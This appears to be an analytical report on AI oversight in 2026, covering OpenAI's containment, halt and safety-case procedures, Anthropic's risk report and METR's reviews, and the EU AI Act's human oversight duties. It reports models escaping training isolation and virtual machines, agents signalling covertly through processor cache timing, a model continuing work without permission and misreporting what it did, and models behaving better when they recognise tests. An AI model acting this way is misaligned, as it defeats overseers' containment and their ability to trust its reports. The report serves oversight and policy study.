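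OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September a research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. It exploited a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the procedures that now apply.

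| Procedure | Failure it addresses | Who decides | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | A model in training contacts or attacks outside systems | OpenAI | Flaws that its own models found in the containment |
| Central halt | Staff know of a problem but the run continues | A researcher or an automated monitor | A maximum delay of 35 seconds, stated by OpenAI |
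| Safety case | A run starts without a documented argument that it is safe | OpenAI approves each case | Guidelines on what a case should contain |
| Review before each stage | A model gains wider access before its safeguards are ready | Safety advisers and leadership, overseen by a board committee | A release that OpenAI held back |

### Between the alarm and the halt

OpenAI already had an emergency rule when the September model got out. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text). The system passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research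 teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff therefore took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. In the Dagstuhl framework's terms, this was a failure of intervention after successful monitoring.

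On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
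4. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests. The system is designed to refuse every request if Control Room breaks down. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered across teams and changes often.

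Control Room provides the reliable stop that was missing in September, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide. If staff again hesitated for two and a half hours, the run would end 35 seconds later. A program the model had already started might also keep running, since CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process can continue without new model output. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the halt or how many halts followed false alarms.

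The more useful number would be the time from a breakout to the end of the run. OpenAI could measure it with unannounced drills, a form of planted-error test, by simulating a harmless breach and timing how long the run continues.

### Training without live internet access

OpenAI cuts off internet access while training frontier models because it cannot yet rely on their alignment, or tendency to act as people intend, during training. It now adds virtual machines and network barriers to its sandboxes to isolate the whole cluster from the internet. For tasks that involve browsing, it built an offline copy of web material. OpenAI will keep the rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but it did not say what improvements would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

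The main evidence comes from red-teaming, in which OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines, and others communicated between isolated machines by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

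OpenAI repaired these flaws and contributed patches to the open-source software involved. The tests made the containment stronger, but a list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to bypass security, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. Uber's 73 runs without a crash, for example, were too few to show that its car was safe.

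Red-teaming uses existing models, while a training run is meant to produce a more capable one. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find unknown weaknesses, and that complete isolation is not feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

### Safety cases and the failures they leave out

A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, supported by evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. One for a training run might look like this:

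- **Claim:** the run will not harm outside systems.
- **Evidence:** red-teaming found no open route to the internet, and in drills staff stopped a simulated breach within minutes.
- **Assumptions:** the red team examined every route, the new model is not much better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers, and staff will respond in an emergency as they did in drills.

Writing the argument down lets a critic attack each part. It also forces a company to admit which assumptions have no evidence behind them.

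An unknown failure defeats a safety case by making one of its assumptions false without anyone noticing. A case written on 19 September could have cited OpenAI's network isolation and its 30-minute rule for pausing a run. Within a day, a DNS error had broken the isolation and confused staff had missed the deadline.

The effect on the overall risk can be large. Let p be the probability of serious harm if the argument is sound, q the probability if an assumption is false, and u the chance that one is false:

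probability of harm = (1 − u) × p + u × q

Suppose the case puts p at 0.01%, and u and q are both 5%. The probability of harm is then about 0.26%, or 26 times the figure in the case. Reducing p to zero would lower it only to 0.25%. It is much more useful to reduce q with safeguards that work whatever went wrong, such as a fast halt or, in Hansson's example, lifeboats. But the formula can't give the true risk, because nobody can measure u.

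OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Yet by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. The approved documents may therefore be much less rigorous than what a nuclear regulator would call a safety case.

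The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Their recommendations, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include removing tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and keeping records of its actions in storage that nobody can alter. These records would not prevent a breakout, but investigators would need them to find out which assumption failed.

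### A review before each stage

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment among its own staff, and another before external deployment to customers. The safeguards change between stages because a model that employees use for practical work needs access that a model in training does not. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that staff can connect internal models to the internet, Slack and the company's code. The review before internal deployment may therefore matter as much as the one before release.

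Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, who have a commercial interest in releasing the model, make the final decision to approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. In November, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

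OpenAI cancelled plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October after tests found that it sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. This is good evidence that testing can stop a release despite commercial pressure, but one case does not show how many flawed models pass.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which existing tests missed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for long periods. The behaviour appeared only when staff began to use the model. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those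 they missed to be minor.

That replay tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence that they would catch new ones. The stronger argument for staged deployment is that the failures appeared among a limited number of monitored users, while OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

### Anthropic's argument that risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It argues that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The previous report had rated this risk very low.

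The argument resembles a safety case, with eight main claims and a list of limitations. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For this danger, the argument depends mainly on the model being either well aligned or not capable enough to do great harm.

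Anthropic bases its judgement of "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion only if they can't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could mislead the testers, and earlier models may have created a false sense of security in the same way. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation.

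The report also discloses procedural failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists several, including one in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

### METR's review in October

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models and their risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

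Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. To cause a catastrophe, a model would probably have to carry out a long and difficult plan without being caught. If it can't do that, the risk is low regardless of its aims or how well the monitoring works.

Safety arguments based on what models cannot do stop being valid as models improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. These arguments may therefore have to be replaced before the safeguards can be improved.

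Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring test result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result. These doubts are compatible with their best guess.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to 4.2% if a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, but to about 0.6% if it would pass 10% of the time. A pass justifies confidence only if someone has measured how often the tests catch misaligned models.

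The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence alone would have. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured.

Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response but kept its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later replied publicly to METR's November work on the pace of AI research, not to the review.

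### Access, independence and freedom to publish

Anthropic gave METR far more information for that later work, which led to a report on the pace of research and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). "Automated R&D" means AI systems doing AI research.

| | October: misalignment | November: automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff |
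| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Many, in the report on the pace of research |
| METR's conclusion | Risk low, but the report was inadequate to rule out misalignment | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

Redaction increased along with access. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees trade secrets can't publish them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research (reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious if faster progress is itself the danger, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to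 the public.

METR's terms in November offered some protection, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. A right of veto is more dangerous than a right to redact, because the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, but readers cannot tell from a set of favourable published reviews whether a company has suppressed others.

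Outside reviewers can also lead a company to correct itself. In the spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published two versions of its review, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

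Preparing for outside review can expose errors. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns cases in which the company's models gained access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

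Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also used its own model to look for misconduct by its models. An outside reviewer might do this differently.

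METR is only partly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but its research depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. Unlike the European Commission, which can demand information by law, METR has to be invited, so a company that disliked one review could decline the next.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who can explain what the documents mean. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

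Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes their posts. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the three researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly.

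OpenAI said an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

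Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers can answer only the accusations they have heard. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but those commentators had no access to the investigation either. A company does need to protect confidential information, including details of security flaws that an attacker could use.

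The dismissals can weaken outside review even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest precaution is to share less. METR would then receive less complete answers and could not tell what was missing.

OpenAI could reduce this effect by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which staff may talk to the reviewers and what they may disclose. An employee who wanted to share something else would need to be able to ask someone who does not manage the project. In its statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would embed them in the company. How much those assessors can find out and report will depend on whether they may question staff privately and publish conclusions that OpenAI disputes.

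## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include stand-alone ones for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the oversight duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so evidence on whether it will work has to come from experiments and older rules.

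The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a bank or an employer, which uses it.

### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current wording of the duty, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which makes it a procedural safeguard in the engineering sense.

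The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
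- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The list does not mention time, so an overseer with ten seconds per case could have all five abilities but rarely get to use them. For automation bias, the Act requires only awareness, which a provider might try to create with a warning in the manual.

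Bringing a system to a halt in a safe state can also be harder than switching it off. A test car travelling at 44 mph, for example, needs a way to slow down without causing another crash.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

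How much a second checker helps depends on how many matches are wrong to begin with. Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Suppose 96 of 100 matches are false, and each checker confirms 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. One checker would confirm about 29 false matches and 3.6 true ones, so 89% of the confirmed matches would be wrong. Two independent checkers would both confirm about 8.6 false matches and 3.2 true ones, so 73% would still be wrong.

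The real result would probably be worse, because the same resemblances tend to mislead both checkers. The rule is much more useful with an accurate system. If only 10% of matches were false, about 1% of those confirmed by two independent checkers would be false.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great harm in these areas. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

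### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell people when a stand-alone high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

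Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. The minimum would be too short for some uses, such as breast screening. A missed cancer may be found two years later, and a clinic that had deleted its logs could no longer check the software's score.

The Act has a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to make informed decisions about AI. Until July 2026, providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Now they only have to support its development and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. This makes the competence requirement in Article 26 more important, but that article does not define competence either.

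The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart can show who is responsible but not whether that person has been trained, has time to read the cases or can overrule a manager who wants faster decisions.

### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

*Article 72* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to continue collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale and throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

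Those requirements include Article 14, so a provider has to consider whether people can still oversee the system effectively, as well as whether the model is still accurate. This duty is the Act's best legal basis for measuring how overseers perform in practice. But deployers have much of the evidence, such as records of overrides and later outcomes, and Article 72 says only that they "may" provide data.

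Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, which the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
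| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

Like the US database of medical device reports, this reporting system works better for events that someone notices, such as a robot injuring a worker, than for harm that appears only across many cases. A woman whom a hiring system ranks too low sees only her own rejection, and she and the employer may both have no reason to suspect the software. Incident reporting therefore depends on Article 72 monitoring to detect this kind of harm.

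The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### The timetable after the July 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law in its Official Journal, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them.

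| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

The postponement covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26. The regulation's explanation of the delay does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting and are in another chapter. However, those two articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so the articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

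Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without complying with Article 14. The exemption would continue even if drift made the tool much less accurate, and it gives the company a reason to avoid the redesign that would fix the problem.

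For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2027. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), notes that the amendments also strengthened parts of the Act, for example by adding prohibited uses and giving the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

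### Late standards and draft guidelines

The legislators attributed the delay partly to missing harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by European standards organisations. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the legislators also cited missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities, and they told the Commission to have supporting material ready before the new dates.

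Article 14 sets no test for whether people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a standard on human oversight could largely determine what the duty means in practice. The standard could require providers to measure how many errors typical users catch, but if it requires only a description of the oversight measures, most providers will do no more than that.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. An employer, for example, could not avoid the duties on high-risk systems by having someone approve each of the software's rankings.

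The human oversight duty closes a gap in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it stops applying as soon as a person has any role in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

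Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight has a more fundamental problem than reviewers who approve everything. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" human input.

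The policies that asked for meaningful input generally wanted overseers to be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Article 14 asks for much the same abilities. Green argues that the evidence is against all three:

- **Overriding.** People often override algorithms in the wrong cases. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
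- **Understanding.** Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and in one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.
- **Avoiding over-reliance.** Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

He sees a contradiction behind these results. A government adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

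Requiring human oversight that does not work can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about the software's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that when it does, it raises the concerns about errors and biases that the court had set aside.

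Oversight policies can also shift blame to the people with the least control. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had chosen to use software that he knew was usually wrong. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a written policy makes the operator responsible in advance.

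Green's argument about legitimacy is stronger than his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners overrode many of the tool's errors. Later evidence is also mixed, but the Swedish breast screening trial and Vaccaro's pooled experiments both found gains over people working without AI. An agency whose only alternative is unaided staff could reasonably adopt such a system, even if its overseers sometimes override it wrongly.

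### Evidence and public approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to remove the human reviewer or reject all algorithms.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was, and Green includes facial recognition by police among them. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

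| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then test the system with the professionals who would use it. After adoption, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

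The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve the algorithm. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal would put responsibility on the leaders who choose a system, and it would expose missing evidence before anyone was harmed. However, Green offers no evidence that councils can tell sound algorithms from bad ones, though he demands such evidence for human reviewers. Approval before adoption also becomes outdated as software changes. A new version of the Swedish trial's screening software changed which women would get a second reader, and a council could not fully review every such update. The case for public approval is therefore stronger on democratic grounds than on accuracy. People who will be subject to a system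 should have a say in it, even if their representatives sometimes choose badly.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues created a small market for jobs and loans with real payments.

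In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results to predict who would perform or repay well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from 91% to 85% in hiring.

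That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much the applicant had repaid. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
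| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No gender discrimination | Nationality bias remained |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

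The AI's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination. Suppose staff choosing between a man and a woman pick the man 48% of the time on their own, and the AI recommends him 70% of the time. If they follow the AI in one case out of five and their own judgement in the rest, they choose the man in 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 48% = 52.4% of cases. An organisation could therefore report that its overseers often disagree with the system and still pass on the system's bias. This result contradicts some of the guidance Green examined, which treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight.

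The experiment also tested Article 14, though it was not designed to. The researchers told professionals in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade, and the professionals were free to ignore the recommendation. They had information about the system's limits, an explanation of its output and the power to override it, but these measures did not prevent discrimination.

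The overseers still probably made the result much less biased against women than if the generic AI had made every choice, because they followed its advice so loosely. The payments gave professionals a reason to accept discriminatory advice, since most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. A real employer has legal reasons to resist such advice, but also commercial reasons to want the most productive applicant. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

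### Can oversight be designed to work?

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) still regard human oversight as essential, but want organisations to stop relying on individual reviewers. They recommend that organisations set guidelines on when to override, give reviewers a way to justify their overrides, regularly monitor final decisions for bias, and show reviewers data on their own performance. The professionals interviewed had asked for clearer guidance and feedback. These remedies are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

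The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warned in a 2025 paper that many common assumptions about human oversight are too optimistic. Like the Joint Research Centre, it treated this as a reason to design oversight better.

Although they reach different conclusions, Green and supporters of better design both want to test how people and algorithms work together. Green also sees promise in asking people to judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer, as in the cognitive forcing designs. They differ on what should happen when nobody has done the test. Green would keep the system out of use. The AI Act lets a provider put a system on the market once the design has been assessed as meeting the requirements, and most providers of stand-alone systems will make that assessment themselves.

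The Act addresses part of Green's criticism. It makes providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee, so a company that sold an unreadable interface could not easily blame the user. It also prohibits some uses and requires public authorities to register their high-risk systems, which informs the public that a system exists but does not give anyone a vote on it.

### Which duties can be measured

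*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. The table applies this distinction between checklists and experiments to the duties in the Act. The measurements are suggestions that the articles do not prescribe.

| Duty | Evidence on paper | Possible measurement |
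|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Training certificate | Ask overseers to predict which cases the system will get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warning in the manual | Compare their accuracy on wrong outputs with and without the AI's suggestion |
| Override or reverse an output | Written right to override | Planted-error test, with correct outputs included |
| Stop the system safely | Description of the stop button | Unannounced drill, timed from the first alarm to a safe state |
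| Two-person verification | Two signatures | Planted false matches, with the two answers recorded separately |
| Competent overseers with authority | Organisational chart | Time per case, and the share of overrides that managers reverse |
| Monitoring after sale | Monitoring plan | Share of deployers that supply outcome data |
| Incident reporting | Completed template | Audit of a sample of cases for incidents that nobody reported |

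Stopping the system is the easiest duty to test, because a drill has a clear result. Compliance with the time limits for reporting known incidents is also easy to check. Awareness of automation bias is the easiest duty to satisfy formally, because a deployer could show that every overseer had read the warning. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had also read a warning.

Override counts are easy to collect but need the most care, because a regulator that rewarded a high count would encourage people to reject correct outputs. A planted-error test would measure how many errors people catch, but Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate, so an authority that found a rate of 30% would have to argue that this was not "effective" oversight.

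Discrimination is even harder to detect, because no single decision reveals it. If about half of applicants are selected, an auditor would need data on about 1,600 men and 1,600 equally qualified women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in their selection rates. Few employers hire on that scale, but Article 72 makes it possible for the provider to combine data from many deployers. The Commission could encourage this by asking for override and outcome data in the monitoring template due in September 2027, though the template is voluntary under the regulation.
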